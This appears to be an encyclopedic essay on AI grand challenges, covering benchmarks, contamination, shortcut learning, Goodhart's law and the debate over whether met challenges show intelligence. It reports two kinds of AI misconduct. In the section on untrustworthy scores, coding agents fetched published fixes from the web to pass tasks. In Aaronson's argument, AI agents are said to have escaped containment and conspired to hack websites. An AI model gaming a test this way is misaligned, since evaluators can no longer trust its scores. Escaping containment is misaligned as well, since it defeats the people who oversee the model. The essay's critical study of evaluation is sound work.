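# Grand challenges of artificial intelligence: which were set, which were declared solved, and what that showed

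## What a grand challenge is and how one comes to be called solved

A grand challenge in artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard task that researchers announce publicly, with a stated goal, to direct research and mark progress. Such challenges have involved conversation, chess, driving and puzzles drawn on coloured grids. Raj Reddy, in *Grand Challenges of AI* (2019), defined a grand challenge as a goal-directed research effort that is difficult to accomplish and has "distinct metrics". AI100's *What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, traces the idea's influence in AI back to at least a 1988 speech by Reddy.

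Other definitions also depend on metrics. Hoare and Milner (2004), in *The UK Grand Challenges Exercise*, wanted a goal announced one or two decades ahead, with its own clear criteria for success or failure. A 2002 conference in the United States shows why such criteria matter. It produced five challenges for computing, including "a teacher for every learner" and "conquering complexity". More than twenty years later, Jensen, Lopresti and colleagues (2025), in *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, found progress on them hard to assess because most had no specific goal or metric and at least two had subjective aims.

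A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It sets no point at which the problem counts as solved. Some system always has the top score, but that may mean very little. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, reports the principles that the computer scientist Stuart Shieber proposed for prizes. One is that the criteria be absolute, so that beating the other entrants is not enough. In practice, benchmarks and challenges overlap. Researchers turn a benchmark into a challenge when they attach a target and a claim to it, and the questions from an old challenge often remain in use as a benchmark.

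### The parts of a challenge

In an invented example, a cooking school offers a prize for a program that understands recipes. It collects ten-step recipes and changes one step in each so that the dish would fail, for instance by replacing sugar with salt or setting the oven far too cool. The task is to name the spoiled step. The scoring rule is the share of recipes the program gets right, and the bar is 90%. Twenty home cooks, working without a time limit, scored 93%. This is the human baseline, the score of people on the same test under stated conditions. The school is the judge. It also states in its announcement what success would show, namely that a program that clears the bar understands cooking.

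Real challenges have the same six parts, though some are often vague or missing. The bar is sometimes explicit. The 2016 contest of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, offered a $25,000 prize for 90% accuracy, and the best entry scored 58%, according to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022).

Human baselines are much less dependable. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and just one reported the time limit for its human participants.

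Even a stated human baseline may not be an average person's score. François Chollet devised the grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI, and his *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) reported that each puzzle had been solved by at least one of three high-IQ people. For the second version, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, required that each evaluation puzzle be solved by at least two people within two attempts. Both standards show only that some people can solve each puzzle.

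The rules of a game, an answer key or a panel may determine whether a challenge has been solved. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the broad sense of a machine with the breadth of human ability, has a panel but no scoring rule, so how the panel would decide is an open question. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that requires an expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

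The people who set a challenge tend to give the least attention to the claim that links the test to a larger ability. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two of that challenge's designers, concedes that such proposals rarely come with a solid argument for that link.

### From a score to an ability

The school uses spotting a spoiled step as a surrogate for the broader ability to cook, which also involves tasting, substituting ingredients and getting four dishes to the table at once. Every test is a surrogate to some degree, and a small gap between the test and the ability does little harm. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for is called construct validity. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence of it.

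To stop entrants from memorising answers, the school publishes 400 recipes for practice and will award the prize based on 400 others that it keeps secret, called a held-out set. Keeping such a set secret is hard because testing a company's model over the internet means sending the questions to the company. ARC Prize therefore calls some of its puzzles "semi-private", meaning that only systems under official test receive them. It asks the companies not to retain the data, replaces the test with a new version about once a year, and compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. If the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked.

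Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a system's training material. Suppose home cooks blog about the published recipes and name the spoiled steps. A model trained on those blogs may simply recall the answers. The locked recipes could be contaminated too if the school took them from a famous cookbook, because a model trained on the book could match each spoiled recipe to the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: copied test files, write-ups and teaching materials, practice questions added in later training, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Filters that search for exact matches miss paraphrases.

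A program can also do well on new recipes without any knowledge of food. The staff who spoiled the steps may have written longer sentences than the cookbook's author, so that picking the longest of the ten steps usually works. This is a shortcut, a way to score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects real cases, such as image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but failed when the cow stood on a beach. The researchers also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. It did well on new pictures of the same kind, but it had learned where in the picture each shape usually appeared, and when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Testing it on more pictures of the original kind would never have exposed this. To rule out the sentence-length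 shortcut, the cooking school would have to rewrite every step to the same length and run the test again.

The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do. One team lets its model answer each recipe once and scores 84%. Another team gives the same model a table of oven temperatures, takes a majority vote over five attempts at each recipe, and wins the prize with 91%.

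Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that it often affects results on long tasks more than the model does. On one set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a common harness differed by only 4.9 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that such comparisons had lacked. Swapping harnesses changed about as many outcomes as an unchanged rerun did. This control makes their evidence stronger, at least for coding. But they also found exceptions. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another, and a difference of that size could easily be enough for a system to reach a challenge's pass mark.

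A test is saturated when the leading systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the result is R, their index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading scores converge. The standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/m), where m is the square root of the number of questions. They use the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results.

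Suppose the five best recipe programs score between 94% and 96% on the 400 locked recipes. Then m is 20, R is about 0.29 and the index is about 0.92, in the band that Akhtar and colleagues label very high. If m is instead the full 400, the same scores give an index of about 0.19, which counts as low. Their finding that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated therefore depends on how they chose to account for noise. When they checked this by using the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, so it deserves more trust than the count of highly saturated ones.

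They also found that hiding the test questions did little to delay saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks had private questions. Saturation is not the same as human-level performance, because systems can pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another.

### Four verdicts

"Solved" covers several different outcomes, and four verdicts keep them apart.

A challenge is *met as written* when a system reaches the announced target under the announced rules and the score holds up. IBM's Deep Blue did this in 1997 when it defeated the world chess champion. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), commentators largely concluded that chess could not require intelligence if a simple search and a massive database were enough to win. This reaction is an example of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it.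 It bears on whether winning at chess shows intelligence, but the challenge was still met, since the goal was to beat the champion by any method.

Some challenges are instead *met by a method their designers did not think should count*. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge tried to exclude any sentence that could be resolved with word statistics. Language models trained on large amounts of text still scored above 90%, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little evidence that the models could reason reliably with common sense.

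The third verdict, *score not to be trusted*, applies when the score is in doubt because of contamination, loose scoring or looking up the answers. Liu and Han let coding agents use the web in early runs, and in 71% of the trials with two families of models, the agents fetched the published fix from the site that hosted the code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

A challenge is *never settled* when nobody agrees on what counts as passing or who decides. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, but Turing did not define an official contest. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus dismissed one reported pass, arguing that the testers had made the test artificially easy. He added that a harder version would still measure human gullibility.

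Verdicts and expectations can both change as evidence comes in. *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, classed a championship chess program as completed, a professional-standard Go program as "too difficult" and automatic translation from Russian as a failure of the 1960s. A program met the Go challenge in 2016, and AI100 later counted a translating telephone among the goals that researchers had fully or significantly reached.

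### The main challenges by date

The dates below follow Cohn and Reddy for games, driving and exams, and Kocijan and colleagues for the Winograd challenge.

- 1950: Alan Turing proposes the imitation game, now called the Turing test.
- 1991: Hugh Loebner founds a regular Turing-test contest with a grand prize of $100,000.
- 1994: The program Chinook masters checkers.
- 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess.
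- 2005: Five driverless cars finish a desert course set by DARPA, the research agency of the US military.
- 2011: Hector Levesque publishes the Winograd Schema Challenge.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.
- 2017: The program Libratus beats top professionals at two-player poker.
- 2019: A language model reaches 90.1% on the standard Winograd questions.
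- 2019: A system from the Allen Institute for AI scores 90.7% on a New York eighth-grade science exam.
- 2019: Chollet publishes the first ARC puzzles.
- 2020: Researchers release MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects.
- 2024: OpenAI releases SWE-bench Verified, 500 repair tasks from real software projects.
- 2024: A preview of OpenAI's model o3 scores 88% on the first ARC test, above the nominal human baseline, at an estimated $20,000 per task according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).
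- 2026: Reports on new leading models omit MMLU, on which several models had passed 90%, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes.
- 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks in Liu and Han's runs.

### Three views of a met challenge

On one view, meeting a challenge is real evidence of intelligence. Chollet wrote that if a machine could solve the ARC puzzles at a human level, people could program it by demonstration to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. A looser form of this view is common in practice. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities.

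The opposing view is that systems pass the test without having the ability it is meant to measure. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that success on a test tells us nothing about what caused it. Its example is a program that generates possible ARC grids for people to label in advance. Much of the final score would then be due to the people who did the labeling.

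Reddy's talk presents challenges as tools for research, a view on which it hardly matters whether the winner is intelligent. A prize lets entrants choose their own methods, attracts outsiders and costs the sponsor nothing unless somebody succeeds. The competing teams together often spend more than the prize is worth. Cohn accepts that competitions drive progress but warns that they more often reward small improvements and can draw a field towards whatever is easy to score.

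The three views disagree first about whether the method matters. A win by brute search is as good as any other if only the result counts, but it may not count at all if the challenge is meant to show an ability. They also disagree about how well success on one task predicts success on others, and about how much contamination and shortcuts should reduce confidence in a high score. Another dispute is over how much of a result to credit to the model rather than to its harness and the money spent on computing. Those who see challenges as tools judge them by the techniques and discoveries the effort produced. All three views also imply forecasts about what machines would do once they had met a given challenge, and enough time has passed to check those forecasts for the older challenges.

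## The view that a met challenge is real evidence of intelligence

In a 2026 Comment in *Nature*, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued that machines have already reached artificial general intelligence. According to the lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". Johnson, reporting for the university, names the other three as Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks.

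In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made much the same claim in 2023 about that year's models. They expected those flawed systems to be remembered as the first true AGI, just as the ENIAC of 1945 is now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. About a week later, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared their essay to Marvin Minsky's supposed belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

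The view draws on three arguments, which have different weaknesses.

### Judging machines as we judge people

The behavioural argument is the oldest:

1. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. The same behaviour should count equally in a machine's favour.
3. Some machines now do what we accept as a sign of intelligence in people.
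4. Therefore we should credit those machines with intelligence.

Turing's test rests on a version of this view. According to *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis, Turing implied that a computer could imitate a person well enough to fool a questioner only if it thought like a person.

Chen and colleagues spend much of their Comment rejecting requirements for intelligence that people don't meet either. Nobody knows everything or masters every task, so a machine shouldn't have to. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and still reason well. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

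Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the demand that a system must both pass a test and work in a particular way, for instance by manipulating symbols according to logical rules. They argue that passing should be enough, and that if it is not, the testers should amend the test. Other critics predict that a certain kind of system will never pass, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say a pass proves those critics wrong.

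The second premise is the doubtful one. A law exam is informative about a person because someone who passes it can usually do many related things. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves concede that a pass does not show this about a model whose developers tuned it to the exam's types of question.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence about its intelligence. His example is a machine that looks up its replies in a table listing a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would be far too large to build, but the machine could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing imitations.

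*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, goes further. It argues that nobody has an alternative explanation for people's intelligent behaviour, whereas engineers know how language models work. The models predict the next piece of text, which Vannacci says explains what they do without any appeal to understanding. That conclusion is too hasty, because knowing that developers train a model to predict the next word does not tell us what the model had to learn to do it well, or which new problems it will solve. Bergen, who helped write the original Comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

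Maudlin's table is harder to dismiss, but it proves only that a pass does not guarantee intelligence. A pass can still be good evidence of intelligence if a machine is unlikely to pass without it.

### One system, many unlike tests

The cumulative argument tries to show exactly that:

1. A machine may pass any single test by some cheap method.
2. A cheap method that works on one test seldom works on a very different one.
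3. One system now passes a great many tests that have little in common.
4. A broad ability explains this better than a separate trick for each test.

Older systems did not support this argument. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that Deep Blue only played chess, and that MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. By contrast, they found the models of 2023 general in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. They considered the last most important because it lets a model attempt tasks that its designers never imagined.

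Chen and colleagues also rely on more than one test, and they arrange the evidence in three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two.

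How much passing many tests proves depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose a system with no broad ability has an even chance of passing each of ten tests by a shortcut. If the chances are independent, it will pass all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Now add a one-in-ten chance that a single shortcut works on every test. The probability of ten passes becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher. Adding another forty tests would hardly lower this probability.

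Paying for practice material is an obvious candidate for such a method. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that go to doctors, PhDs and other experts for writing questions and model answers aimed at precisely the abilities that benchmarks measure. A company with enough money can buy practice for many different tests, one after another, which is a serious problem for the second premise. The problem is smallest where nobody could have practised, so a pass on an unfamiliar kind of task should count for more than another good exam result.

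AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On interactive ARC puzzles, where a system has to work out the goal without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness. The range of subjects supports the cumulative argument, and the ARC result is the hardest to attribute to training on similar tasks. But the model scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

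The argument also works only for a single system. In the same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The discovery therefore does not count as Astra's.

Agüera y Arcas has since offered a reason to expect one broad ability behind the scores. He argues that a model has to learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word in texts on every subject, so mastering language opens up an unlimited range of other tasks. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that in people, brain damage can destroy language but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models show no such clean separation. Joscha Bach, an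 early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent machine would learn better than people do from far less reading. Most tests do not measure how much a system had to read first, so a high score does not answer his objection.

### Terms set in advance

The third argument is aimed at the sceptics themselves:

1. Before the result, sceptics named a feat that they would accept as decisive.
2. A machine performed that feat under the agreed conditions.
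3. People who set terms in advance must accept the outcome.
4. Therefore those sceptics must accept that the machine has what they said the feat would show.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), makes the angriest recent version of this argument. He says that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, up to the million-dollar Clay Millennium Problems. By September 2026 both had happened. Aaronson has no patience with people who now say that nobody ever doubted this would happen, and that some other feat would really change their minds, when he expects machines to perform that feat next year.

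Aaronson proposes imagining that the past few weeks' news had been sent back twenty years, and asking whether one's earlier self would have seen in it the beginning of an AI singularity, a runaway growth in machine capability. He answers yes, and says we can't take that judgment back now.

Aaronson's argument is a good test of whether people are honest about their own past opinions. It is weaker against sceptics in general, because it relies on his memory of what "many of us" used to say and doesn't apply to sceptics who never agreed to his colleagues' terms. Those terms also concerned when to be alarmed about AI, and a person can be alarmed by a machine without calling it intelligent.

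Often no one had set terms. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the resulting dispute largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. No result could have settled that, because they had not agreed on a definition beforehand.

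Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that a friend had proposed a similar thought experiment, suggesting that most people in 1995 would have judged today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. They probably would have, but they would have been relying on first impressions, and people's first impressions of machines have been far too generous before. In 1966 users grew attached to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist with a handful of prepared responses, and some attributed feelings to it. Béchard acknowledges that standards have shifted partly because people better understand what intelligence involves.

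### The AI effect

Complaints about moving goalposts are much older than language models. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point around 1970. People usually quote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but according to his CV, he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

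The misquotation is about the name of a field. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, making the same complaint in the 1970s, that nobody calls a thing AI any more once it works. Engineers may relabel a working program without any opinion about whether it thinks. Tesler was talking about how people see themselves. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Only Tesler's version bears on whether a met challenge is evidence of intelligence.

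Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other. A machine that behaves intelligently but plainly lacks self-awareness makes them uncomfortable, and they deny that it is intelligent to relieve the discomfort. Krašovec also claims that the denial always comes after the result.

The word "always" is wrong, because philosophers used the look-up table against Turing's test long before any language model existed. Even a correct account of why people object would not show that their objections are mistaken. Krašovec himself defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous, effective decisions based on sensing an environment, and he calls early symbolic AI unintelligent on those grounds, because it only applied preset rules. He therefore agrees with McCorduck's chorus of critics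 about those programs, and his definition gives him a reason to.

### Learning or evasion

The main objection to the charge is that people sometimes drop a criterion because a machine's performance reveals that it was a bad one. Dwarkesh says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, but when it arrived, it did not. He concluded that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow and that work involves more than he had realised, such as learning continually on the job.

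In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 suggests using a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to tell such learning from evasion. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's laws proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to their model to fit what they had already observed, without predicting anything new. By this standard, publishing a new ARC test with its own definition of success is legitimate, while inventing an excuse after each result is not.

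Combined with timing, this gives a usable test of whether an objection moves the goalposts. Critics who recorded an objection before the result did not invent it to escape that result. Critics who object afterwards should show what was wrong with the old criterion, either by identifying the shortcut the machine used or by pointing to an expected consequence that failed to appear. They should also commit to a new criterion that a machine could meet.

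Some critics do better on this test than defenders of the view might like. Maudlin passes on timing. When another commenter asked whether outputs alone could ever persuade him, he said no, so he has never accepted the kind of goal that a typed test offers. Dwarkesh also passes, though less comfortably. He names the expected consequence that failed to appear and sets a new standard, the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, but he also predicts that by 2030 he will be listing further missing abilities. Anyone who has had to revise a criterion several times should have less confidence in the next one. The same history also counts against the view, since each time a machine met a bar that had seemed sufficient, some of the expected abilities were missing.

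In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, although OpenAI's own charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Marcus answered Huang with criteria from an earlier bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, in which Marcus and Brundage set out the terms, lists ten tasks and says that a panel of judges will decide the outcome. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity chosen by Brundage. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity chosen by Marcus.

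Marcus did not move the goalposts here, because his criteria were on record before Astra existed and he can lose. If the judges find that AI has done eight of the tasks and he then calls them too easy, it will be fair to accuse him of moving the goalposts, unless he can show what shortcuts the systems used.

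## The view that systems beat the test and not the ability

Anyone who says that a machine passed a test by a shortcut is relying on a more general argument about tests:

1. Nobody can test a broad ability such as understanding directly, so a challenge tests a surrogate.
2. The designers chose that surrogate because people need the broad ability to do it.
3. A machine need not do it the way people do.
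4. Therefore nobody can infer from a machine's success that it has the ability.

Designers often state the second step openly. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* described researchers' proposal to give machines school science exams. It listed as an advantage that the questions require "versatile, commonsense world knowledge just to parse", but acknowledged that a pass does not necessarily imply real intelligence, in machines or in people.

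Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that people are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is, so they misjudge which tasks are hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. A designer who picks a task because clever people find it hard may therefore pick one that a machine can do with little of those people's ability.

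The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. A machine can pass a test without using the ability being tested, but it might use that ability, and only evidence about the particular case can show whether it did. The classic example of how to collect such evidence is a study of a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions about arithmetic, the calendar and music by tapping its hoof. A commission of 13 people correctly concluded in 1904 that no trickery was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questions whose answers the questioner did not know. He reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when the questioner did not.

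Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which it could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which it could not. The horse was responding to tiny head movements that von Osten had no idea he was making. After asking a question, people bent their heads slightly forward, and the horse began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioners jerked their heads up a little, and the horse stopped.

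An earlier trial with smaller blinders had nearly hidden the effect. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had looked around the edge. Hans was right in 72% of these doubtful tests, but in only 24% of the 25 tests when he certainly could not see. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight. Together they give a success rate of about 53%, which makes Hans seem far less dependent on sight than he was.

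Hans was remarkably good at reading people's movements. Pfungst distinguished this ability from arithmetic by changing something that would not matter to a horse that could count.

### Shortcut learning

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that machine learning researchers named models that rely on shortcuts after the horse Clever Hans. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help make its predictions. The language model BERT did better than chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by checking for the word "not".

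This happens because training favours any rule that gives the right answers on the training examples, and usually several rules do. In the pictures of stars and moons described earlier, a network could tell them apart by shape, by position or, because the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels. All three rules worked until the researchers moved the shapes, which made the position rule fail.

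Geirhos and colleagues take a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes when lower ones would do. They advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its success. Those who claim the ability therefore bear the burden of proof. But critics bear some of it too, because to call a shortcut an adequate explanation, they have to say what it is and show that it accounts for the score, as Pfungst did.

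### Goodhart's law

Nobody intended the pneumonia program to recognise hospitals. But once money or reputation depends on a score, people have a reason to look for ways to raise it without improving the ability it is meant to measure. This is the concern behind Goodhart's law. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

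Suppose two programs enter the invented recipe contest with cooking abilities of 50 and 70 points out of 100. Before anyone trains for the contest, their test scores equal their abilities. Each team then has ten weeks to prepare. A week spent teaching a program about food adds 1 point to both its ability and its score. A week spent drilling it on spoiled steps adds 4 points to its score and nothing to its ability.

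| | Ability before | Score before | Ten weeks spent on | Ability after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 50 | 50 | Drills | 50 | 90 |
| Program B | 70 | 70 | Food | 80 | 80 |

Program A reaches the 90% bar and wins, although it is now 30 points worse at cooking than its rival. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when raising the measure further doesn't help the real goal, and strong when it harms that goal. If each week of drills also lowered Program A's ability by a point, it would win with an ability of 40, and the law would be strong.

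"On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment" proves that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Goodhart's law is therefore no reason to dismiss every score that somebody has tried to raise. A score's value as evidence depends on how far it could rise without any gain in ability.

Drilling for a test is only one way to raise a score without raising the ability. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, which also includes deliberate gaming and cases where the link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. Their fourth kind requires no training for the test, because anyone who picks the top scorer is partly picking whatever else affects the score, including luck. A company that tests many versions of a model and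 publishes only the best result will benefit from this. According to research by Singh and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, selective reporting has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

### First steps and hopeful names

Even a real improvement in ability may not lead to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In machine translation, researchers soon built a mechanical dictionary, but five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only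 the simplest ones. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon, resents being told to come down, and can report steady progress until he reaches the top.

Mitchell calls this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term that Dreyfus took from Bar-Hillel. She notes that people described Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as a step, or a first step, towards something much more general.

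The comparison shows that progress alone doesn't prove the goal is within reach, but it doesn't show that a particular line of research cannot get there. Dreyfus needed a separate argument for that. He argued that everyday activities such as using language depend on human ways of processing information, including a tolerance for ambiguity, that a digital computer cannot have.

Mitchell also blames the names researchers choose. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and then try to convince people that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). When systems beat the human baseline on such tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better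 than humans at reading.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that the makers of GLUE and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, presented them as tests of general language understanding or vision but chose tasks largely for convenience and not from any theory of those abilities. They compare these benchmarks to the museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. The museum, which the Muppet Grover visits, claims to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

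Shared tests became common in the 1980s for speech recognition and machine translation, where the test could closely resemble the job. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but they object to using a finite set of tasks to support a claim about a general ability. This objection goes too far, since every school exam is finite and teachers still learn a good deal from some of them. A finite test can support a broad claim if its questions fairly sample what the claim covers, so a great deal depends on how benchmark makers choose the questions.

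### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

To examine this question in their 2025 review, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 and recorded how each benchmark's subject was defined, its questions chosen and its answers scored.

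Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. In 12.3% of cases the makers relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Such material can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

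Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define the ability
- keep other skills from affecting the score
- choose representative questions
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- compare models statistically
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim that the test measures the ability

They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it a generally valid test of that subject. They are less comfortable with its use as a test of logical reasoning. So a score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one.

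The review counts what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, but a badly documented test may still measure the right thing. The experts also had to make difficult judgements, and on 46 papers that two of them reviewed, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that missing statistics do not make every reported difference noise.

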